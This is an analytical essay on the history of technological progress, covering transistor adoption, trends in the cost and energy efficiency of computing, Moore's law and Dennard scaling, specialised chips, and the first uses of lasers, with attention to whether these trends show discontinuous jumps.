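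The first transistor radio, the TR-1, was not a big advance over its rivals in price or size. During development, Haggerty had the engineers fit their circuit into the case of a small Emerson tube radio, which measured 6¼ by 3 by 1¼ inches. The TR-1 was to measure 5 by 3 by 1¼, only a fifth less in volume. A company had already tried selling a pocket radio with miniature tubes after the war, but it failed, partly because it looked like a hearing aid.

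Cheaper radios followed quickly. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, the Japanese company that became Sony began selling a transistor radio in the United States in March 1955 for $29.95, which would be 40 percent less than Regency's price five months earlier. But transistor radios were slow to displace tube radios. By 1955 the industry had made fewer than four million transistors, and American factories produced that many tubes every two working days.

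### Televisions and telephone exchanges

The transistor's poor performance at high frequencies and high power probably explains why portable television did not arrive until about 1960. Television signals arrive at tens or hundreds of megahertz (millions of cycles per second). The best mass-produced transistors of the early 1950s reached only about 10 megahertz, and they required great care to manufacture. In 1954 a Bell researcher made one that reached 500 megahertz by letting impurities soak into the surface of the germanium to form a much thinner middle layer. But this was a laboratory sample, still far from being a cheap part, and a television also needs considerable power to drive its picture tube.

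Tubes were improving in the meantime, partly because of competition from transistors. Nelson found in 1962 that tubes still outsold transistors by roughly two to one in dollars and were cheaper for most uses where size and efficiency didn't matter much. In a large part of electronics, the transistor overtook the tube about a decade later than its invention or its first use in a hearing aid would suggest. Computer makers, who had their own reasons to hurry, switched sooner.

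The telephone exchange is the most informative case because several common explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. Bell had invented the transistor, AT&T held the patents and ran most of the American network, and its managers had wanted electronic switching since before the war. The company was using some of its own transistors by 1953. Ignorance and the price of a licence therefore can't explain why electronic switching took until 1965.

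Reliability explains much of why hearing aids adopted the transistor before telephone exchanges did. Suppose that a transistor lasts five years on average and that failures come at a steady rate. A hearing aid with three transistors would then break down about every 20 months, which is a nuisance, but the owner can send it back. An exchange with 100,000 of the same transistors would have more than two failures every hour, and a telephone company expects an exchange to work for decades.

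Ross reports that manufacturers eventually got germanium transistors down to fewer than one failure in 100 million hours of use. At that rate, the same imaginary exchange would lose one transistor about every six weeks, which a repair crew could handle. Transistors that were good enough for hearing aids in 1953 had to become thousands of times more reliable before they were suitable for the telephone network.

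## The transistor in computers

The drawbacks of vacuum tubes were especially serious in computers, so computer makers had obvious reasons to want transistors. ENIAC, an American machine of 1946 and the first general-purpose electronic computer, had 17,468 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts. But a large computer needed thousands of transistors, while a hearing aid needed three. All-transistor computers became common only from 1959, about six years after transistor hearing aids.

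### From tubes to transistors

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) dates the transistor's entry into computers to 1953–56. Some of the early machines were trials, such as the "feasibility" computers that Bell Labs built under the name TRADIC, the second of which was Leprechaun, according to a survey by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL, 1961). Manufacturers also combined vacuum tubes and transistors in the same machine. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) lists the Univac II of 1957 with 5,200 tubes and 1,200 transistors. The first machines on its list with transistors and no tubes, including the IBM 7090, date from 1959.

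IBM designed the 7090 in a hurry. According to Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090*, a contractor on a missile-warning radar network was under orders to use transistor computers, so military demand brought the transistor into computers, as it had into radios. IBM announced the machine in December 1958 and installed the first one a year later. The 7090 was compatible with its tube-based predecessor, the IBM 709, so comparing the two shows fairly clearly what replacing tubes with transistors achieved, although IBM also borrowed heavily from the engineering of Stretch, a more ambitious computer it was developing.

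Estimates of the gain in speed vary. IBM advertised the 7090's internal speed as "at least five times faster" than the 709's, and IT History Society's *IBM 7090 Data Processing System* gives six times. The European physics laboratory CERN, which used both machines, put the gain at about four times in *Just add "0"*. CERN's estimate is probably lower because real jobs also wait for tapes and printers, which did not speed up as much as the circuits.

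Sources disagree more about the rental. A typical 7090 rented for $63,500 a month in 1960, and the Army survey's average for a 709 was $55,200. On these figures the 7090 cost about 15 percent more to rent, though a claim still circulates that it cost half as much. Computer History Wiki puts the difference at one third more. Brent Hilpert, who cited the 709 figure in a message that brian (2010) quotes on a mailing list about old computers, warned that such rentals may not cover the same equipment.

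The largest change was in power use. BRL's *IBM 709* (1961) gives readings from individual sites, from 70 kilowatts at a naval test station in China Lake, California, to 205 at Hughes Aircraft. The air conditioning at China Lake drew another 87 kilowatts. Koomey and colleagues put the 7090 at 28 kilowatts.

| | IBM 709 (tubes) | IBM 7090 (transistors) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (709 = 1) | 1 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 times faster |
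| Monthly rental | $55,200 | $63,500 | 15% higher |
| Power | 70 to 205 kW | about 28 kW | 2.5 to 7 times lower |

Customers got roughly three to five times as much computing speed per dollar of rental. Whether that was a bigger improvement than expected depends on how fast computing was already getting cheaper.

### One measure from clerks to microprocessors

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built the longest consistent record of that trend. Because an adding machine and a modern computer do very different things, he scored each device as a multiple of the speed of a person doing arithmetic by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

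For the oldest devices, the score depends on how fast they add. In a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column of numbers by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, so the machine was six times as fast. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula by Kenneth Knight, a researcher at RAND, in which the score rises with the amount of memory and the length of the numbers, and falls with the time spent on calculation and on input and output. For later machines he used *benchmarks*, standard sets of programs that engineers time on each computer. He then joined these measures into one continuous series.

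Chaining measures in this way can accumulate errors, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague had an ordinary personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. For arithmetic, at least, chaining had introduced little error over a century of machines.

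Nordhaus calculated the cost of a computation by adding operating costs to the cost of owning the machine, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. He concluded that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since manual calculation, depending on the measure. In his detailed figures for 1850 to 2006, which differ slightly from that summary, machine speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, the computing an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy by 7 trillion, and the computing an hour's wages could buy by 73 trillion.

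### The break came before the transistor

Nearly all of this improvement came after the Second World War. Before the war the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Nordhaus estimated that the trend in cost most likely changed in 1944, though the data can't separate that year from the years around it. The transistor was not invented until December 1947. The new technology of 1944 was the computer built from vacuum tubes, which radio makers had been using for decades, together with new ideas such as storing the program in the machine's memory.

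Electronic computing brought a sudden jump in speed as well as faster growth afterward. The median machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900–39. That put it about 165 years ahead of the earlier trend of 2.4 percent growth a year, or about 50 years ahead of the faster nineteenth-century trend of 6.2 percent. Nordhaus warns of large errors in all the data before 1945. The cost per computation fell much less at first, by a factor of about 3.6, because the new machines were so expensive.

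The transistor arrived in the middle of a trend that was already very steep. Nordhaus estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period:

| Years | Fall in cost, percent a year | Main technology in new computers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | Mechanical and electromechanical |
| 1945–55 | 45.1 | Tubes |
| 1955–65 | 42.5 | Tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 36.3 | Transistors, then chips |
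| 1975–85 | 21.6 | Chips |

The rates are logarithmic, so at 69 percent a year costs halve every year, and at 45 percent they halve about every 18 months. Costs fell slightly more slowly in the decade when transistors replaced tubes than in the decade before, though the difference is far too small to be statistically meaningful. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several series, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's, and found a similar long-run rate, with computing per dollar growing tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s. Some of the series reuse data that the roboticist Hans Moravec compiled, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

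Nordhaus's method also detects changes in the rate of progress better than sudden gains. He fits a continuous line whose slope can change every ten years, so a sudden gain in 1959 would appear only as a somewhat steeper slope for 1955–65. Given the uncertainty in his estimate for that decade, the gain would have had to be roughly ninefold, or five years of progress, to stand out. His results therefore make a sudden gain of ten or more years of progress unlikely, but they can't rule out a gain of two or three years.

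The 7090 fits within that limit. It offered three to five times as much computing per dollar as the 709, which equals about two and a half to four years of progress at the rate of the time. The 709 was also a little older, so the 7090's lead over the trend was smaller still, and well short of the ten years at which AI Impacts begins to count a jump as moderate.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

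Koomey and colleagues divided Nordhaus's performance scores by measured power to get the number of computations each machine could do per kilowatt-hour. From 1946 to 1958, when nearly all the machines used tubes, this number doubled every 1.35 years. They report "a large jump" in the transition to transistors. The doubling time was 1.18 years between 1958 and 1963, and 1.55 years from 1963 to 1981.

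The change in those doubling times is not reliable. The new computers differed so much in efficiency that the estimate for 1958–63 is compatible with anything from almost no growth to a doubling every seven months. Between 1959 and 1961, the most efficient did over a hundred times as much computing per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Using transistors did not guarantee an efficient computer. The NCR 304 of 1959 had 4,000 transistors and no tubes, yet it did less than half as much computing per kilowatt-hour as the tube-based IBM 704 of 1956.

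The best transistor machines were well above the old trend. Extending the line that Koomey and colleagues fitted to 1946–58 gives a prediction for 1959, and the 7090 did about 39 times better than predicted. Tube-era efficiency was growing by 51 percent a year (again a logarithmic rate), so the 7090 was about seven years ahead:

$$\frac{\ln 39}{0.51} \approx 7$$

The 39-fold gain amounted to only seven years of progress because computing efficiency was already rising more than tenfold every five years. In a slow-moving field, the same gain would have been a jump of centuries. If the tube-era trend had continued to 1981, it would have reached slightly more computations per kilowatt-hour than the first IBM personal computer achieved that year. That trend is based on only ten machines, so projecting it over more than twenty years is very rough, but the projection suggests that the gain happened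 once and that slower growth afterwards erased the lead over the tube-era trend.

### Why the two measures disagree

The two measures differ because one divides speed by power use and the other divides it by rental cost. If the 7090 was five times as fast as the 709, used about a quarter of the power and cost 15 percent more to rent, it would perform about 20 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour but only 4.3 times as many per dollar.

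The transistor's main strength from the start was its low power use. Koomey and colleagues estimate that a basic switching circuit made from transistors uses about a tenth of the power of one made from tubes. Computers did not become correspondingly cheaper, because transistors were still expensive and much of the price of a large machine went to its memory, tape drives, assembly and design, which the switch to transistors did not make cheap.

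Using less electricity also saved customers little money. If a 709 and its air conditioning together drew 200 kilowatts day and night, and electricity cost two cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would be about $2,900 a month, or 5 percent of the average rental, so even a computer that used no electricity would have been only about 5 percent cheaper to run. Cheaper power likewise mattered little to factory owners who installed electric motors, because power was a small share of their costs.

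Some customers cared more about power use and size than price, including the armed forces, which wanted computers that could fit in aircraft and missiles. The transistor was also more reliable than the vacuum tube. Nordhaus acknowledges that his index leaves out reliability, size and portability, so it misses several of the transistor's benefits. This matters for arguments about AI takeoff, because an invention can make new uses possible that the most-watched measure doesn't capture, even if that measure stays on trend.

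Designers could also use the power savings to build bigger, faster machines. IBM's Stretch, finished in 1961, had about 200,000 transistors and drew 100 kilowatts. That was more than the tube-based 704 drew, but Stretch was about 76 times as fast.

The cost of computing followed a smooth trend, with no visible acceleration when transistors completely replaced tubes in computers. The transistor may still have made a difference to cost. Tube computers had been improving through smaller tubes and lower currents, and that progress may have been close to its limit. If so, costs would have levelled off without a replacement. Nobody can observe what would have happened to tube computers after 1960, so we can't tell from the data how much of the later progress was due to the transistor.

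These gains also took decades to matter much to the economy. In Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment were 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and still only 2.3 percent in 2000. Computing started from a very small base, but its price relative to wages fell by 47 percent a year in the six decades after the war, compared with 6 percent for electricity in the half century after its introduction.

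### The dispute over the MOSFET

The MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor), a second kind of transistor that dates from 1959, has led to disagreement about whether the first kind was the right one to examine. In a MOSFET, the current is controlled by the voltage on a metal plate called the gate, which a thin layer of oxide insulates from the silicon. The gate needs almost no steady current, and engineers can make the device very small, so nearly all modern chips use MOSFETs.

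The forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed the histories of 50 technologies for discontinuities. He judged that the transistor's history "maybe" included one, probably with the MOSFET. He rated the possible jump as big because he credited the MOSFET with starting the long growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned this, asking which metric was supposed to have jumped. He pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than junction transistors, and that their size advantage took decades of further work to develop. By the 1990s, a MOSFET was a twentieth the size of a junction transistor. Another participant in the discussion added that Nordhaus's data on computing costs show practically no change in the rate of progress around 1959.

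Shah asks the right question, but Sempere's list doesn't answer it, because Sempere rates the importance of each change without measuring it against a trend. Sempere also credits transistors with a big drop in the price of radios, but the first transistor radio cost more than a portable tube radio.

The appeal to Nordhaus is weaker than it seems, because no computer of 1959 contained MOSFETs and that year's cost trend couldn't have shown their effect. A fairer test is the trend in the 1970s, after Intel's first microprocessor, which was made of MOSFETs, went on sale in 1971. Nordhaus's rate of improvement in 1975–85 was the lowest since the war. It then rose to 74 percent a year in 1985–95, a statistically strong change. Part of that rise may be due to his sample, which shifts from large computers to personal computers around then, and to his move to new benchmarks in the same decade.

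If the MOSFET caused the faster progress after 1985, that effect began about 25 years after its invention. Sempere may therefore be right that it was the more important transistor for computing, but the evidence supports Shah's view that it did not cause a sudden jump.

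## Integrated circuits and Moore's law as a shared driver of many trends

Hearing aids, radios, telephone exchanges and computers adopted the transistor at different times. But from the 1960s, the makers of such products increasingly bought the same component, the integrated circuit, and its cost fell quickly for decades. A sudden fall in that cost would have affected every product that contained chips, so chips are a good place to look for simultaneous jumps in many fields.

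### More components on each chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that holds many transistors and the connections between them. Jorgenson (2004), in *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, credits the invention to both Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments in 1958 and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor in 1959.

A few years later, Gordon Moore, Fairchild's director of research, explained the economics in a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). The cost per component is at first almost inversely proportional to the number of components on a chip, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. With too many components, however, a larger fraction of the chips turn out faulty, so at any time there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50,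 and it had been doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from only five data points.

Moore also predicted many uses for cheap chips, including home computers, automatic controls for cars, portable telephones, wristwatches, telephone switching and radar. He was right about the range of uses, but these products arrived over several decades.

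By 1975 the number of components on a chip had grown about as fast as Moore predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and cleverer designs that wasted less silicon accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. He thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Most people now quote this version of *Moore's law*, and it held well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years.

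The microprocessor helped make the chip a shared component. In 1965, Moore had worried about how to spread the cost of designing a large chip that only one customer needed. Intel developed its first microprocessor for a Japanese company's calculator, but because software determined what the chip did, Intel could sell the same design to other customers.

### Why smaller transistors were better in every way

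Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, and more components don't by themselves make a computer faster. The link to speed comes from a 1974 paper in which Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink a MOSFET and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the reasoning for a shrink by a factor κ (kappa), typically 1.4 from one generation of chips to the next.

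About twice as many *gates*, the small groups of transistors that perform logical operations, then fit in the same area. Each gate switches 1.4 times as fast and uses only about 36 percent as much energy per switch. The heat from each square millimetre is the product of the number of gates, the electrical load on each gate, the clock rate (how many steps the chip takes per second) and the square of the voltage:

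$$\kappa^2 \times \frac{1}{\kappa} \times \kappa \times \frac{1}{\kappa^2} = 1$$

The chip therefore gets no hotter, even though it has twice as many gates and runs 40 percent faster. It also costs about the same to make. One change improved cost, speed and energy use, and chipmakers could repeat it with every generation. Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, writes that Dennard's paper became a roadmap for the industry.

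Chipmakers did not follow the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reports that manufacturers kept the voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and avoided overheating by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. Designers also doubled clock rates with each generation, although faster gates alone would have raised them by only 40 percent. As a result, the heat per unit of area rose about thirtyfold. Some of the growth in computer speed came from letting chips produce more heat, which could not continue indefinitely.

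### A model of the shared driver

A simple model makes it clearer what a common component should do to many fields. Let $x$ be the number of transistors a dollar buys and $m_i$ the performance metric of field $i$. Suppose that

$$\ln m_i = a_i + b_i \ln x$$

The constant $a_i$ sets the field's starting level, and $b_i$ is how strongly its metric responds to cheaper transistors. Doubling $x$ doubles the metric if $b_i$ is 1 and quadruples it if $b_i$ is 2. The table shows what happens if $x$ grows 40 percent a year and what an additional, sudden tenfold jump would do.

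| Response ($b_i$) | Normal growth of the metric | Effect of a tenfold jump in $x$ | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% a year | 3.2 times better | 6.8 |
| 1 | 40% a year | 10 times better | 6.8 |
| 2 | 96% a year | 100 times better | 6.8 |

The last column is the same for every field because a metric that jumps further was also growing faster. A jump in the shared driver therefore adds the same number of years of progress in every field, which makes it easy to recognise. Correlation between the metrics is much weaker evidence of a shared driver, because any two steadily growing quantities will be correlated, even if they are unrelated. A better test is whether the metrics depart from their trends at the same time.

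The model also shows how steady growth in $x$ can produce scattered crossover dates. Suppose a watch becomes practical at one chip price and a home computer only when chips are 1,000 times cheaper. If $x$ grows 40 percent a year, the computer will follow the watch by about 20 years, even though chips improve steadily throughout. If $x$ instead jumped tenfold, products that would have become practical over the next seven years or so would all do so at once, and later ones would arrive nearly seven years early.

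In reality, $b_i$ isn't constant. Jorgenson notes that chips make up less than half the cost of a computer. If they make up 40 percent, halving their price cuts the computer's cost by 20 percent, but halving it again cuts the remaining cost by only 12.5 percent. The response weakens unless designers find uses for more chips. The model also leaves out the reliability problems and redesigns that delayed the transistor in telephone exchanges, so it works best for fields that already depend on chips.

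### What the long series show

Long records of information technology show steady progress, but they provide less support for a single driver than they seem to. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues re-analysed six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. Two series cover storing information, two transmitting it and two calculating with it, and one of each pair takes account of cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation series run from mechanical calculators through tubes and transistors to chips, and the storage series run from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks.

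Koh and Magee had found roughly constant exponential growth in all six, across these changes of technology. Nagy and colleagues tested this with a more flexible curve for performance $y$ at time $t$:

$$\ln y = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\left(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right)$$

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, and if λ is negative, each doubling takes less time than the last. They found a significantly negative λ in all six series. Taken literally, a curve with negative λ reaches infinity on a particular date, but they point out that this is physically impossible and that the estimated dates are too uncertain to mean much.

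They also tried two exponentials joined at a break. After a penalty for the extra parameters, this fitted slightly better in five of the six cases, but the differences were too small to distinguish gradual acceleration from an abrupt bend. They required the two pieces to meet at the break, so their test could detect a bend but not a jump.

The early dates are also a problem for the shared-driver model, because chips can't explain progress made before they existed, and magnetic disks and optical fibre improved largely through inventions of their own. Similar growth in storage, transmission and calculation could come from a common driver or from several industries improving quickly for separate reasons.

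Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, rejects the suggestion that chips improved steadily because Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy that companies planned around. He cites more than 40 long-run cases of exponential progress, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, and says nobody had made a prediction in any of them except Moore's. He also argues that computing had already improved by seven orders of magnitude before 1965. This evidence shows that exponential progress doesn't require a prediction, but companies may still have kept chips on schedule by planning around Moore's law. Magee's claim that Moore's law merely continued a 50-year trend also fits poorly with William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing began to fall much faster during the war.

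Wider surveys find similar regularity. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, credit Farmer and Lafond with showing in 2016 that long-run trends are best described as random walks around an exponential. In a random walk, a lucky year permanently raises the starting point for later years, so a trend can move off its earlier path even if the underlying rate of improvement stays the same. This is a reason to be cautious about apparent changes in the rate, including the acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found.

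Singh and colleagues sorted about 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 kinds of technology and estimated how fast each improves from its patents' positions in the citation network. The estimates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for some network software. If a single driver explained both extremes, the fastest technology would have to respond to it at least 60 times as strongly as the slowest. It is more plausible that many technologies depend little on the price of transistors. Researchers had measured performance directly in only about 30 of these technologies, and the method can't detect jumps in performance because it gives each technology a single constant rate.

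### The acceleration of the mid-1990s

A change in how fast chip prices fell gives a better test of the model. Memory chips of a given quality became 27,270 times cheaper between 1974 and 1996, a fall of about 37 percent a year. The decline in chip prices sped up sharply in 1994 and 1995, when, according to Jorgenson, microprocessor prices began to fall by about 60 percent a year (more than 90 percent on a logarithmic scale). He attributes this to the industry bringing out a new generation of chips every two years instead of every three.

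This bend in the trend was fairly small when measured in years of progress. In ten years on the shorter cycle, the industry would get through five generations of chips. Those would have taken 15 years on the old cycle, so the industry would be only five years ahead.

Computer prices also began to fall faster in 1995, but the acceleration was much smaller, as the model predicts for a product in which chips are less than half the cost. The size of the acceleration is uncertain because statisticians have to estimate how much better each new chip is. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes an index by Byrne and colleagues that counts transistors. This index indicates a milder boom in the 1990s than the official figures do.

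The acceleration coincided with a rise in American productivity growth, which began in 1995. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers were spreading without a visible gain in productivity. This became known as the *Solow paradox*, and Paul David later compared it to the early years of the dynamo. Jorgenson calculates that the industries producing information technology accounted for nearly half of the rise in growth after 1995, though they generated less than 5 percent of national income. Investment in information technology by the rest of the economy also contributed.

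Cummins and Violante (2002) estimated that the quality of American equipment and software improved by 4 percent a year after the war and by more than 6 percent a year in the 1990s, and that the improvement accelerated in every industry. This resembles the broad rise of factory productivity in the 1920s, but the breadth is partly a result of their method. They based the estimates on price indexes for 24 types of equipment and software, so an industry that bought more computers would show an improvement even if it used them badly.

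European firms could buy the same chips, but productivity in Europe grew more slowly. Studies that Coyle and Hampton review credit information technology with a major role in the acceleration of American productivity growth in 1995–2005 and find that Europe gained less, though the effect varied by country. A change in the pace of chip improvement affected computer prices almost at once, but the economic gains depended on how each country's firms used the computers. Even in America, productivity growth accelerated 24 years after the first microprocessor.

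### The end of Dennard scaling

Cost, speed and energy use began to improve at different rates in the early 2000s, because voltages largely stopped falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the *threshold voltage*, at which the transistor turns on. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, and lowering the supply voltage alone would have made the chips slower. From the generation of chips with features of 130 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the supply voltage fell slowly, if at all.

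If the voltage stays fixed, the last factor in the heat formula, $1/\kappa^2$, becomes 1. Each generation then produces about twice as much heat per unit of area if clock rates keep rising, and 40 percent more even if they stay the same. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on keeping heat per unit of area constant. The number of transistors per chip kept growing after 2005, but designers could no longer use all of them to make one processor faster.

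Clock rates stalled around 2004–06 because every manufacturer faced the same physical limits. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called *cores*, on each chip. Two cores at half speed can do as much work as one at full speed with less energy, but only if the work can be divided. Coyle and Hampton compared standard tests that time a single task with tests that measure how many tasks a system completes when it runs several at once. Single-task performance improved more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks completed kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015.

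The decline in computing costs slowed on all the tests. Coyle and Hampton report their rates as base-10 logarithms, which the table converts into ordinary annual rates of decline. The last row is for *graphics processing units* (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel.

| Type of computing | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, many tasks | 44% | 22% | 11% |
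| Whole numbers, single task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Decimals, many tasks | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Decimals, single task | 30% | 17% | rose 15% |
| GPUs | – | 28% (from 2006) | 17% |

The cost of computing on ordinary processors fell by an average of 36 percent a year in 2000–05, 19 percent in 2005–15 and 3 percent in 2015–22. The total decline from 2005 to 2022 would have taken only about five years at the 2000–05 rate, so by 2022 ordinary processors were about 12 years behind that trend. This probably overstates the shortfall, since costs may have fallen unusually fast in 2000–05. Coyle and Hampton also chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points in advance, so their method can't date the slowdown precisely, and their tests mostly cover high-end servers.

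The paper's abstract says that the decline in the cost of computing slowed only after the mid-2010s, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. The average annual decline roughly halved after 2005, both for ordinary processors and in all the paper's combined indexes of processors and GPUs. How much the decline slowed after 2015 depends on how quickly users switched to GPUs. If the share of computing done on GPUs grew by 30 percent a year, the combined cost fell by 19 percent a year in 2005–15 and 17 percent a year in 2015–22. If that share grew by only 10 percent a year, the combined cost fell by about 4 percent a year in 2015–22.

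### Specialised chips

Thompson and Spanuth (2019) argue in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* that the shared trend is breaking up. For decades, most users bought similar general-purpose processors. Their purchases paid for better processors, which attracted more users. If a company designed a specialised chip for one job, general-purpose processors soon caught up with it. Once general-purpose processors improved more slowly, a specialised chip kept its lead for longer and became worth the cost of designing. But each customer who switches to a specialised chip leaves less money for improving general-purpose processors.

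Thompson and Spanuth therefore expect a "fast lane" of uses with specialised chips and a "slow lane" of uses without them. Specialised chips work best when a calculation divides into many parallel parts, follows a predictable pattern, needs little access to memory and doesn't require great precision. Demand must also be high enough to pay for the design. They find that supercomputers with specialised processors have been improving in energy efficiency almost five times as fast as those with only general-purpose processors.

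They date the slowdown in general-purpose processors too early. Citing official price data, they say that performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 2000–04 and by less than 10 percent a year since 2008. Coyle and Hampton argue that official indexes miss much of the progress, and their average for 2005–15 is equivalent to an improvement of about 23 percent a year. But later figures support the idea of two lanes, as performance per dollar rose about 3.7-fold for GPUs and only 1.25-fold for ordinary processors between 2015 and 2022. Those data don't cover the chips behind the newest AI systems.

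The two lanes are partly linked. GPU improvement also slowed after 2015, and both kinds of chip depend on the same expensive progress in manufacturing. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, of which only three still did by 2019. They projected that, if trends continued, the market would support only one such company by sometime between 2026 and 2032, though they offered this as a sign that the trends couldn't last. Cloud computing also lets firms rent specialised chips they could not afford to buy.

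The split also follows the type of calculation more closely than the field. Image recognition, speech recognition and translation had little in common as branches of engineering, but all of them could use *deep learning*, in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from examples. Thompson and Spanuth say that deep learning wasn't competitive at image recognition before specialised processors arrived. Once these fields adopted it, they could all benefit from the same faster chips. In the terms of the model, they have acquired a new shared driver, and a jump in it would affect them together. Fields that can't recast their problems for deep learning would have to wait for ordinary processors to improve.

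## The laser in science, manufacturing, medicine and shops

From the 1960s, many industries bought chips, and all of them benefited as chips got cheaper. Lasers also reached many fields, including surgery, metalworking, surveying and retail, but most had to wait for their own kind of laser. The first laser worked in 1960, and doctors used one to treat an eye a year later. Chipmakers did not start mass production with extreme ultraviolet light until the late 2010s. They produce this light by heating tin with a laser.

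### One principle, many devices

Atoms that have absorbed energy can release it as light. Albert Einstein proposed in 1917 that passing light can trigger this release, and that the new light has the same wavelength and direction as the original. A laser uses this effect to amplify light. A lamp or an electric current *pumps* energy into a crystal, gas or semiconductor, and mirrors send light back and forth through the material until it forms a strong beam.

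A laser beam has nearly a single wavelength and spreads very little, and a lens can focus it to a tiny spot. Because *intensity* is power divided by area, even a weak beam becomes intense when focused this way. One milliwatt, about the power of a laser pointer, amounts to 100,000 watts per square centimetre when focused on one square micrometre. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* explains that no lens can make ordinary light more intense than it was at its source. The sun's surface gives off about 6,300 watts per square centimetre, so even a perfect magnifying glass could not make sunlight as intense as the focused milliwatt.

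The material in a laser determines its wavelength, and the wavelength largely determines its uses. *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) studied every American laser producer and sorted their products into nine families. Carbon dioxide lasers emit infrared light at 10,600 nanometres and can cut thick metal. Helium-neon lasers emit red light at 633 nanometres, which suits barcode scanners. Excimer lasers use gases and emit ultraviolet light. Laser diodes are tiny, cheap semiconductor devices.

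Eye surgery needs more than one kind of laser. A ruby laser's red light passes through the cornea, the clear front of the eye, so it can treat the retina at the back but can't reshape the cornea. An excimer laser can reshape the cornea because the cornea absorbs its ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres, almost entirely at the surface, but for the same reason it can't treat the retina. Buenstorf and Heinisch (2018), in *Science and industry evolution*, conclude that, until new designs arrived in the late 1980s, essentially every application required its own type of laser.

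### Six decades of first uses

Theodore Maiman operated the first laser on 16 May 1960 at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, by shining a flash lamp on a ruby rod with silvered surfaces. *Physical Review Letters* rejected his report, partly because its editor thought the work added little new. Others reportedly called the laser "a solution in search of a problem". Charles Townes, one of its inventors, later said that by about 1930 physicists had understood enough to build one.

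The table gives the approximate date of the first practical use in each field.

| Year | Use | Laser | What it improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Surgery on the retina | Ruby | Speed and precision of small burns |
| 1965 | Drilling diamond dies for making wire | Ruby | Drilling of very hard material |
| 1967 | Cutting steel with the help of an oxygen jet | Carbon dioxide | Narrow cuts without contact |
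| 1969 | Measuring the distance to the Moon | Ruby | Accuracy |
| 1974 | Supermarket checkouts | Helium-neon | Speed and stock records |
| Mid-1970s | Printing from computers | Helium-neon | Speed and print quality |
| 1982 | Compact disc | Diode | Sound storage without wear |
| 1983 | Definition of the metre | Several kinds | Precision of length measurement |
| 1988 | Reshaping the cornea to correct sight | Excimer | Precision of tissue removal |
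| 2018–19 | Mass production of chips with extreme ultraviolet light | Carbon dioxide | Fineness of printed features |

Early lasers did not always improve on existing methods. Eye surgeons already used light from xenon lamps to burn the retina, and the ruby laser was not clearly better overall. Lasers probably became the better tool around 1970, when surgeons began to use argon lasers, which emit blue-green light that blood absorbs well.

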